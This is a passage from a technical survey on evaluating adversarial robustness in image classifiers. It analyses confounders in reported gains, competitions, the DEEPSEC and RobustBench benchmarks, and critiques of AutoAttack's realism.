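A common toolkit would not by itself make results comparable. In Croce and Hein's tests, changing the loss cut one network's score from 89.48% to zero, and any toolkit that contains both losses allows both results. Comparable results require a fixed list of attacks with fixed settings, applied to the same pictures under the same budget. RobustBench roughly achieves this by making AutoAttack its standard test. Comparable results also require some check that the attacks suit the defence, because even an identical test is unfair if it is close to the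 best possible attack on one network but finds almost none of another's weaknesses.

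## How much of a reported gain comes from the defence itself?

Even a perfect attack measures the robustness of only one trained network, and that robustness depends on more than the defence. Carmon and colleagues' network, which came first in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 comparison, combined a training method with extra training images. If a paper changes the loss, the network and the data together, its score measures their combined effect, and the method may have contributed little.

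### What else can raise the score

Adversarial training makes a network fit a ball of altered pictures around each training picture, which takes more capacity than fitting the picture alone. A larger network can therefore gain robust accuracy even if the training rule stays the same. Most networks in this literature are residual networks, which are CNNs with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers. WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of filters in each.

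CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those pictures without resisting attacks on new ones. Extra training pictures reduce this problem, whether they are photographs or generated images.

A network trained too briefly has not yet learned to resist the attack, while one trained too long may overfit to its training pictures. Researchers measure training length in epochs, or passes through the training data, and most cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after a set number of epochs. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and choose which to publish. Early stopping means choosing a checkpoint from before robustness starts to decline, and it can raise the score of any method that overfits.

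Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Smaller weights tend to make the network's scores change more slowly as the picture changes, so a larger change to the picture is usually needed to cause a wrong answer.

A batch normalisation layer rescales values by their mean and spread. In training mode, it calculates these statistics from the current batch of images and uses them to update a running average. In evaluation mode, it uses the running average without changing it. If the attack inside adversarial training runs in training mode, the statistics of every half-finished adversarial image also enter the running average, which the network then uses when it is tested.

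### Early stopping and the plain method

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Accuracy rarely drops like this in ordinary training, and most practitioners train for as long as they can.

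The decline also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet network, its accuracy under attack at 4/255 dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

This matters for comparisons because some methods already stopped early and others did not. TRADES, which many researchers saw as a clear advance on plain adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, but its code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then tested the plain method with the same architecture and attack, again picking the best checkpoint, and it reached 57.7%. Under their own, slightly stronger PGD, the plain method reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%.

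Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images is a form of cheating, since it uses the test to make a training decision. Rice and colleagues measured the effect by holding back 1,000 training images and using those to choose instead. Their small network then scored 53.1% rather than 53.3%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. A paper gains far more by comparing its own best checkpoint with a rival's last one.

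They also tried other remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight decay, blanking out parts of the training pictures, and blending pairs of pictures. Only adding data did clearly better than early stopping. With 500,000 additional pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, 6.5 points more than the same small network without them. Wider networks also kept improving, even though they overfitted too.

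### Settings that few papers discuss

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods and found little agreement. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, batch size ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Only two of the 21 used early stopping.

They then retrained the plain method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without extra data, changing one setting at a time. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. The last row shows the effect of changing the defence itself from the plain method to TRADES, with the other settings equal.

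| Change | Network | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10 | 46.43 | 52.19 | +5.76 |
| Optimiser from Adam to gradient descent with momentum | ResNet-18 | 44.04 | 48.51 | +4.47 |
| Twice the width | WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | 52.19 | 53.26 | +1.07 |
| Slightly softened training labels | WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 53.00 | +0.81 |
| Batch normalisation from training to evaluation mode | WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 51.93 | −0.26 |
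| Plain method to TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |

Weight decay changed the robustness score more than three times as much as the new method did. It hardly changed clean accuracy (85.87% and 86.07%), so a researcher who tuned it on clean images would not have noticed its effect on robustness. Using batch normalisation in evaluation mode had little effect on robustness across six architectures, changing accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points, though it raised clean accuracy by one or two points.

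The choice of weight decay can reverse a ranking. TRADES scored 51.54% with the settings of its original code, which include a weight decay of 0.0002. That is 5.1 points above the plain method with a weight decay of 0.0001, but 0.65 points below it with 0.0005. When both methods used the same settings, TRADES led by 1.6 points on WRN-34-10 and by about one point on WRN-34-20.

TRADES probably added something, despite Rice and colleagues' result. They compared the methods under PGD, where the plain method came out slightly ahead, and AutoAttack separates the two a little more. However, TRADES's remaining advantage is small enough for ordinary variation to matter. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with two nearly equal budgets, 0.031 and 8/255, and one setup scored 54.64% with the first and 53.80% with the second. A single-run difference of less than a point is therefore weak evidence that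 one method is better.

### Do these findings still hold?

Recent experiments mostly support them. *Robust Alignment*, a 2026 paper on balancing clean and robust accuracy, includes averages over three runs for the plain method and TRADES on two networks.

*Robust Alignment* reports that, with ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.74% for the plain method and 47.62% for TRADES. With the larger WRN-28-10, it is 50.96% and 51.88%. Switching to TRADES added about 0.9 percentage points on either network, while using the larger network added about 4.2 with either method.

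Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, ran a broader control by reimplementing more than twenty methods, most of them designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. They trained each method three times for 100 epochs, with the same network and optimiser and no outside data, and chose checkpoints using images held out from the training set. On CIFAR-10, the plain method scored 44.33% under AutoAttack. A version with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights instead of their final values, scored 50.49%. The paper does not make clear whether the plain version also lacked the softened labels that the other methods used, so averaging may not account for the whole six-point difference.

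Whatever its exact cause, this difference determines how good the faster methods look. NuAT, the best of them on CIFAR-10, scored 50.10%, which is nearly six points above the plain method but slightly below the averaged version. NuAT did train in less than half the time, which is a real advantage but separate from robustness.

Pan and Yao also show how much a single run can mislead. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which fits two runs at about 47% and a third at about 3%, so a paper based on one run could have reported either figure.

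The choice of method still matters in these tests. Under identical conditions, training on plain FGSM images gave 37.28%, far below the best methods. But identical conditions may not suit every method equally well. NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where the averaged plain method had 26.90%, and different settings might have prevented some of that. Pan is an author of several of the tested methods, including LIET, which did well, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the tests.

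Some papers on new defences now routinely match these settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, uses the same number of epochs, batch size and weight decay for all three training methods it builds on.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A defence can also trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's tests, for instance, weight averaging lowered the plain method's clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. Measuring this loss requires a comparison with an ordinary network, and the same confounders affect that comparison.

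In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. He subtracted the accuracy of an undefended reference from each model's clean accuracy. Most references came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. These were the best model, the median model, the median of the ten best, and the best model up to the year the defended one appeared. He calculated the first three both with and without models marked as using extra data. Another reference was an ordinary network of the same architecture.

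The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points. "Exact matches" leaves out every model for which Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
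| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The gap to the best ordinary model ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, and the gap to a matched architecture from 3.5 to 17.5. Matching by year changes almost nothing, because the best ordinary models appeared early and kept their lead. The ten most robust models in each track do better than the average but trail the best ordinary model by 5.7 to 21.2 points.

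The larger gaps overstate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often learned from huge outside collections of pictures. Removing models marked as using extra data does not solve this. CoCa, which was pretrained on a very large set of images and captions, has the best ImageNet accuracy, 91.00%, with or without that filter. A defended network trained only on the standard pictures could not be expected to match it.

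Comparing each defended network with an ordinary one of the same architecture is better, but 94 of the 184 comparisons substitute a different architecture. An ordinary WRN-40-8, with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, is used in place of the much larger WRN-70-16, even though WRN-28-10, also smaller than WRN-70-16, reaches 96.0%. This probably makes the largest defended networks appear to lose less accuracy than they do. One of them appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

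On CIFAR-100, the error seems to go the other way. Bunzel puts the most robust model there, a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the reference probably comes from the wrong dataset, and the mean gap of 17.5 points is likely too large. The mean gap for the ten exact matches is 14.0 points, though they are also a different selection of models.

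Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption says that no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables are more believable, and they support a drop in clean accuracy of roughly 4 to 14 points for networks of the same architecture, depending on the dataset and the budget.

### Convolutions against transformers

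The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's data is based on Swin-L, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn which patches should influence each other, instead of applying the same small filters everywhere, as CNNs do. This result alone does not show that transformers are easier to defend than CNNs.

A ranking cannot show how much of a gain comes from the defence, because its entries also differ in size, pretraining and training recipe. Layer layout makes a considerable difference too, even among CNNs. Pang and colleagues trained several CNNs with roughly similar numbers of weights and otherwise equal settings, and DenseNet-121 scored 51.58% under AutoAttack while ResNet-18 scored 48.51%. A transformer that beat ResNet-18 by three points would therefore be weak evidence about convolution itself.

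Bunzel's data also give reason for caution about clean accuracy, because the ImageNet model with the highest clean accuracy, about 81.5%, is a ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, while the Swin-L model, a transformer, has 78.80%. A fair test would train both kinds of network at the same size, with the same pretraining data, and tune each with equal effort.

### Taking apart a gain of 17 points

Two entries in the CIFAR-10 rankings show how these effects combine. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped plain method scored 53.42% under AutoAttack. Three years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69%, 17.27 points higher.

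Wang and colleagues used TRADES, a method from 2019, and mainly changed the data. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on CIFAR-10's own training pictures and used it to generate up to 50 million new ones. Two other entries lie between the two and allow a rough breakdown of the gain: Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES, and a larger network by Gowal and colleagues from 2020.

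| Network | Generated pictures | Epochs | Batch size | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20, plain method (Rice) | none | 200 | 128 | 53.42 | |
| WRN-34-20, TRADES (Pang) | none | 110 | 128 | 54.39 | +0.97 |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | none | 200 | 512 | 57.14 | +2.75 |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES (Wang) | 1 million | 400 | 512 | 65.54 | +8.40 |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES (Wang) | 50 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | 70.69 | +5.15 |

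Only the 0.97-point step can reasonably count as the method's effect. That step also includes changes in schedule and batch-normalisation mode, but TRADES had an advantage of 0.96 or 1.25 points, depending on the mode, in Pang and colleagues' own matched runs on this network, so the estimate looks about right.

The 2.75-point difference coincides with a larger network, a larger batch and possibly other changes in training. The larger network probably explains most of it. Wang and colleagues compared two network sizes using one million images and the same training length and batch size, and WRN-70-16 scored 2.19 points higher than WRN-28-10.

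The remaining 13.55 points come mainly from generated data and longer training, whose effects are hard to separate. On WRN-28-10, 20 million pictures and 2,400 epochs gave 67.31%, while 50 million pictures and 1,600 epochs gave 67.17%. The quality of the pictures also matters. With a million pictures from an older generator, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.73% on WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with a newer generator and almost the same training procedure. Pan and Yao warn that very large generated sets may blur the line between training and test pictures and so inflate the scores, which would mean that part of this gain is overstated.

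The share of the gain credited to each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Enlarging the network added about 2.2 points with one million generated pictures but 3.5 points with 50 million, although training length and batch size also differed in the second comparison. Part of the gain therefore comes from data and network size together and cannot be assigned to either alone.

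Methods may still add more than a point. Wu and colleagues' defence scored 56.17% on WRN-34-10 without generated data, about 2.4 points above Pang and colleagues' TRADES on the same architecture, though it trained for 200 epochs instead of 110. The 17-point gain is also still useful to somebody who just wants a robust network. But choosing between the plain method and TRADES requires a test of the plain method on a WRN-70-16 with the same 50 million pictures and 2,000 epochs, and none of these papers reports one.

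## What do the shared benchmarks test, and why do they leave many defences out?

A shared benchmark gives every group the same pictures, budget, attacks and scoring rule, so that two scores at least measure the same thing, although the groups may still train different networks on different data. Researchers have built several since 2017, each partly to fix faults in earlier ones. The best known, RobustBench, accepts only some families of defence, and the earlier attempts largely explain why.

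### The competitions of 2017 and 2018

Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. Independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences, because people who choose the attacks for testing their own defence may overlook the one that would break it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a final round with 107 defences, 91 programs for untargeted attacks and 65 for targeted ones. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 photographs that no team had seen, then ran every defence on the altered images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the ℓ∞ budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

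A defence d earned one point for each correct answer. Its score was the average over all attacks a in the set A and all N pictures Iₖ with labels yₖ:

score(d) = (1 / (|A|·N)) · #{ (a, k) : d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ }.

The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the score. A defence that misclassified every picture under one attack and none under the other 144 would still have scored 99.3%. After the contest, the organisers worked out each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. The table gives both figures in per cent.

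| Place | Defence | Average over attacks | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoising network in front of the classifiers | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding of the picture | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 24 | Random perturbation of the picture | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Adversarially trained network (the organisers' baseline) | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The winning team trained its denoiser on 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Most of these were iterative attacks on several networks at once, and many rival teams presumably submitted similar attacks. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th. Even that score overstates its robustness, because a real attacker could choose the most effective attack for each picture.

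*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the baseline network came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with 95.3%. Its developers then published it, so rival teams could compute its gradients and attack it directly. By the final round, the attacks had also improved and the pictures were different, so publication may not explain the whole drop to 77.3%. But the attackers' lack of access to the network probably raised its early score considerably.

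The organisers of the 2018 contest thought that the 2017 attacks had been too easy to resist, because the attacking programs could not query the defences. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, therefore let each attack send up to 1,000 pictures of its own to the defence for every test image and see which class came back. They also replaced the average with

score(m) = median over images s of [ min over a ∈ A₅ of ‖s − ŝₐ‖₂ ],

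where A₅ contains the five best attacks and ŝₐ is the altered picture with which attack a fools defence m. The minimum picks the most successful attack separately for each image, and the score needs no fixed budget, because it measures how large a change the attacker needs.

The rules also limited which kinds of defence could do well. A defence had to always give the same answer for the same picture, which would have ruled out the randomised defences that came second and 24th the year before. Any picture that a defence failed to classify counted as a success for the attacker, so rejecting a suspicious picture did not improve a detector's score. A defence also had to classify each picture within 40 milliseconds on a graphics card of the time.

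TRADES won the defence track. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced it, reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean ℓ2 distance, among about 2,000 submissions. Denoisers had almost disappeared. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by a team that came second in the targeted attack track, reports, based on what other contestants said, that most winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training. The 11.8% makes it plausible that querying defeated the denoisers, but their near-disappearance does not prove it, because the data, the norm and the attacker's access had all changed since 2017.

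A contest like this still tests a defence against a fairly limited attacker. AutoAttack's Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses the scores for all classes, while the contestants had 1,000 queries and saw only the predicted class. Croce and colleagues also point out that both contests had a deadline, and so could identify only the best defences at the time.

### A register of claims and a flawed platform

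The website RobustML had no such deadline. It listed developers' claims about their defences alongside other people's evaluations. In principle this suits every kind of defence, because evaluators can design an attack for each one. But the site did not require any standard attack, and Croce and colleagues found that outside evaluations were too rare to give a full picture of the field. Readers of such a list can hardly tell an untested claim from one that has survived many attempts to refute it.

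Ling and colleagues took the opposite approach with DEEPSEC (2019), a platform that automatically ran many attacks against many defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) found the platform's results misleading for several reasons, most of which concern the design of the test more than the code.

DEEPSEC's most damaging fault was that it generated adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested every defended network on those same examples. Ling and colleagues described this as a white-box test, but the attacker never uses knowledge of the defence. Carlini compares this to judging one cipher by a weakness specific to another. He allows that the results may give some information about how well attacks transfer between networks.

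DEEPSEC averaged its results over attacks, as the 2017 contest had, and also over threat models. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean a defence stops 60% of attempts by an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time, ℓ0 5%) and then picks a random attack for that norm. No sensible attacker would choose attacks this way. The average also led Ling and colleagues to highlight a defence called NAT as the best on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had left it less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network under every norm.

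The perturbation budgets were also too large. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Some of its other tests went up to 0.6, which is more than an attacker needs to turn every picture grey. On MNIST, the attacker even succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. A competent attack cannot do worse with the larger budget, since every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

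An automatic platform can easily mislead by scoring attacks on different sets of pictures. DEEPSEC counted only pictures that already fooled the undefended network, which left 134 of 1,000 for a single-step attack and all 1,000 for a stronger, iterative version of it. Against an adversarially trained network, it gave the single-step attack a success rate of 39% and the iterative one only 16.3%, although the single-step attack fooled the network about 52 times and the iterative one 163 times.

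Carlini also found errors in all five implementations he examined, four of attacks and one of a defence. DEEPSEC's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST pictures at ε = 0.3, whereas his own version reached 66% on the same network. Running DEEPSEC's version 16 times gave a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences DEEPSEC reported between attacks could have been due to chance. DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a network that was too small, mixed in clean pictures, and stopped after 20 epochs when it needed 83. These errors probably explain why the defence did worse than a weaker form of adversarial training.

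### Curves instead of a single budget

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) avoided most of these faults. They tested 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with 15 attacks, and evaluated each norm and kind of attacker separately. They tailored the white-box attacks to each defence, approximating the gradient where it was unavailable and averaging it over several runs where it was random. Like DEEPSEC, they tested defences under threat models the defences were not designed for, but they said so, as Carlini had asked, and listed each defence's intended threat model.

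Their main idea was to replace a single accuracy figure with two curves. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget, ε, with the attack's effort held constant. For each picture, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack fools the network, then count the pictures the network still classifies correctly at each ε. The second holds the budget constant and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. It distinguishes a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps from one that reaches zero after 100. However, this curve measures the attacker's effort more than robustness, and the number of steps is only a rough measure of effort.

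The ranking of two defences can change with the budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one budget cannot establish that one defence is better. That is true in general, but these budgets are about 13/255 and 38/255, and both networks were trained for 8/255, where TRADES was clearly ahead. The reversal matters to somebody who does not know how large a change the attacker will make, but not to somebody concerned only with 8/255.

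The differences between kinds of attacker are larger. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start. NES and 𝒩ATTACK use only the network's output scores. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages its predictions.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Undefended | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Random self-ensemble |
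|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | The network itself | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| BIM, transferred | A substitute network | 70.3 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 60.0 |
| NES | Output scores | 0.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 79.7 |
| 𝒩ATTACK | Output scores | 0.0 | 48.6 | 55.8 | 48.6 |

The random self-ensemble ranked fourth of the eight models under white-box BIM but first under NES, so NES alone would have made it look the most robust. Dong and colleagues suggest that the variation in its outputs disrupts the gradient that NES estimates from them. Under 𝒩ATTACK, which does not estimate a gradient, the ensemble was only as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network.

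The transferred attack supports Carlini's complaint about DEEPSEC. It left the undefended network with 70.3% accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' network with 70.2%, although white-box BIM fooled the undefended network on every picture. The choice of substitute partly explains why the undefended network did so well. Dong and colleagues made most of the transferred pictures on the TRADES network, and Croce and colleagues later found that adversarial examples from robust networks rarely fool ordinary ones. Another substitute would give different figures, which is a good reason not to rank defences by transferred attacks alone.

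Overall, adversarially trained networks were the most robust in these tests, including under norms they had not been trained on. Croce and colleagues object that the benchmark left out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and that it sometimes reported higher robustness than the original papers. For example, the strongest white-box attack in Dong and colleagues' tests reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 48.3%, but the paper that introduced the network had already reported 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

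### How RobustBench works

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench with these attempts in mind. It is a public benchmark, open to new entries, that tests every entry with the same strong attack and takes the worst case for each picture. It has separate rankings for different data sets and threat models, each with one budget. The table gives the number of entries in the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper and in Bunzel's 2026 study, along with the mean accuracy under AutoAttack from Bunzel's study.

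| Ranking | Budget | Entries, 2021 | Entries, 2026 | Mean accuracy under attack, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 46.69 |

There are also rankings for common corruptions, which are changes that might occur naturally. No attacker chooses these changes, so the score is a plain average over kinds and degrees of corruption, which is quite different from robust accuracy. In 2021, these rankings included 26 models.

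Developers who enter a defence must have a public paper describing the method and give the maintainers the trained weights, which need not be published. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on the network themselves, so the developers can't choose the attack settings. Those choices had inflated many of the scores that Croce and Hein re-examined. Developers who withhold the weights can get a temporary entry with their own AutoAttack result, which RobustBench marks as unverified and may later delete.

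If anybody finds an attack that brings a network's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the maintainers record the result in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries of 2021, the two figures differed by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. The networks' developers had supplied the lower figures themselves, after adding one more attack to AutoAttack. Such small differences are reassuring only to the extent that somebody has tried hard to find bigger ones. The column also discourages developers from tuning a defence to resist AutoAttack in particular, since another attack could expose this publicly.

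RobustBench also includes a check for errors in its own evaluations. AutoAttack prints a warning of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. In 2021 only one entry had this warning, the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose accuracy AutoAttack had overestimated by more than ten points.

The flag would presumably also have detected the unstable TRADES run of Li and colleagues, where Square Attack did far better than the gradient-based attacks. It cannot detect a defence that resists both kinds of attack for reasons other than robustness. But it places a warning beside results that may be wrong, which neither the competitions nor DEEPSEC did.

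A single percentage per network leaves out a lot. Croce and colleagues broke the results of the ℓ∞ models down by class and found that attacks reduced accuracy much more on pictures of deer than on others. They also found that most of these models were underconfident, which means they gave their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. Neither result affects a network's ranking, but both could matter to somebody who wants to use the network.

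### What RobustBench refuses, and why

RobustBench requires a network to have gradients that are generally not zero, to always give the same output for the same input, and not to run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules and have no certificate mostly make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

They give a separate reason for each. Rounding causes zero gradients, which leave Square Attack as the only part of AutoAttack that still works. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and such attacks are usually weaker. An expert can get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function, but the right function depends on the defence. They also say they know of no defence that achieves competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

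Attacks on a random network usually average the gradient over many runs, which is often effective but sometimes not enough. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition for such a network. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and even make certificates possible, but they exclude random networks because they have no reliable standard test for them.

An optimisation loop, such as the search in some purification methods, also obstructs the gradient computation, so evaluators usually have to write special losses by hand for each method. This takes time and skill, and two evaluators may well write different losses for the same method.

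The table sets out what these rules mean for the main families of defence.

| Family | Can it enter RobustBench? |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes |
| Input preprocessing | Only if the gradient survives, which excludes rounding |
| Purification | Not with a search or random noise; a fixed denoiser that runs once could qualify |
| Randomised defences | No |
| Detection with rejection | Not as a detector, because the score has no place for a refusal |
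| Certified methods | Deterministic networks can enter, but the ranking ignores their certificates |

The last row follows from a decision to report only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues consider accuracy under attack much closer to true robust accuracy than most certificates are.

Croce and colleagues say that the restrictions may bias the ranking. They valued reliable results over including every defence, and they promise to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear. Croce and Hein's re-evaluation supports their caution, because every test of a randomised defence gave a lower figure than the published one. A ranking that accepted the published figures would have put masked defences above robust ones.

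But the rules limit what we can conclude from the ranking. In 2021 its best ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entries were all variants of adversarial training. Since the ranking compares only the methods allowed to enter, it doesn't show whether adversarial training beats purification. Dong and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They excluded nothing, adapted their attacks to each defence, and still found adversarial training strongest. They tested 16 models from 2019 or earlier, so their results don't settle the question for newer designs.

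The restrictions do not guarantee reliable results either. Xiao and colleagues' network satisfies all three, yet AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. The restrictions remove only the most common causes of masking, so the benchmark relies on the flag and the extra column for the rest.

### Where the ranking stands

In March 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 66.56% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The leader in Bunzel's July 2026 data is a WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and colleagues that uses a method called MeanSparse. Its accuracy is 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 74% that *Lipschitz Thinking* gives as the record. The best robust accuracy rose by almost nine points between 2021 and 2026, but the figures for both years are upper bounds on the networks' true robust accuracy.

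All 98 entries in that ranking date from 2018 to 2024, but research has continued since then. Pan and Yao, for example, tested more than twenty methods on the same data set in 2026. Developers may have stopped submitting, perhaps because a new record now requires very large networks and enormous sets of generated pictures. A method that raises a small network's score by one point will not come near the top, even if it is useful.

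### Are the attacks unrealistically strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because it changes pictures so much that a simple detector notices. They argue that, in practice, a system could refuse such pictures. They also doubt that results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures carry over to higher resolutions, where these attacks seem even easier to detect.

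Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into coarse and fine wave patterns. It passes the strength of each pattern to an ordinary classifier, for example a random forest, which labels the picture as altered or unaltered. To score an attack, they multiply its success rate against the network by the share of its pictures that the detector misses. The table gives this score as a percentage for the version of the detector that uses only the picture.

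| Data set | AutoAttack | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.33 | 42.67 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 11.00 | 11.67 | 53.00 | 48.33 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 48.33 | 46.00 |

All four attacks fooled the unprotected network on more than 99% of the pictures. With the detector in place, AutoAttack almost never succeeded on CIFAR-10, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the network, succeeded about half the time. The detector missed fewer of AutoAttack's examples on the larger ImageNet pictures than on the small ones.

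This measure leaves out false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If r is the share of altered pictures that the detector catches, and the test contains equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, as the figures suggest, then

false alarm rate = 2r/F1 − 1 − r.

For AutoAttack this gives false-alarm rates of about 8% on CIFAR-10, 34% on ImageNet at 32 × 32 and 39% at 64 × 64. A camera system that rejected a third of its ordinary pictures would be of little use, and part of the apparent gain at the higher resolution comes from flagging more pictures, including clean ones. The detector does much better when it also reads the network's internal values. With logistic regression instead of the random forest, this version caught at least 98% of AutoAttack's pictures on all three data sets and raised false alarms on at most 2% of clean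 ones. The basic observation therefore holds, at least when the attacker is not trying to evade the detector.

This result may not count against RobustBench, because Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network with ordinary training, which a minute change can fool, whereas RobustBench ranks robust networks. AutoAttack begins with a form of PGD that searches for the most damaging change within the budget, without trying to keep it small. On a robust network, even an attack that searches for the smallest change has to make a large one. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the median ℓ∞ change that DeepFool needed was 0.003 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0.047 for TRADES, which is more than 8/255. DeepFool's examples might therefore be much easier to detect on the networks that RobustBench ranks, but this would need testing.

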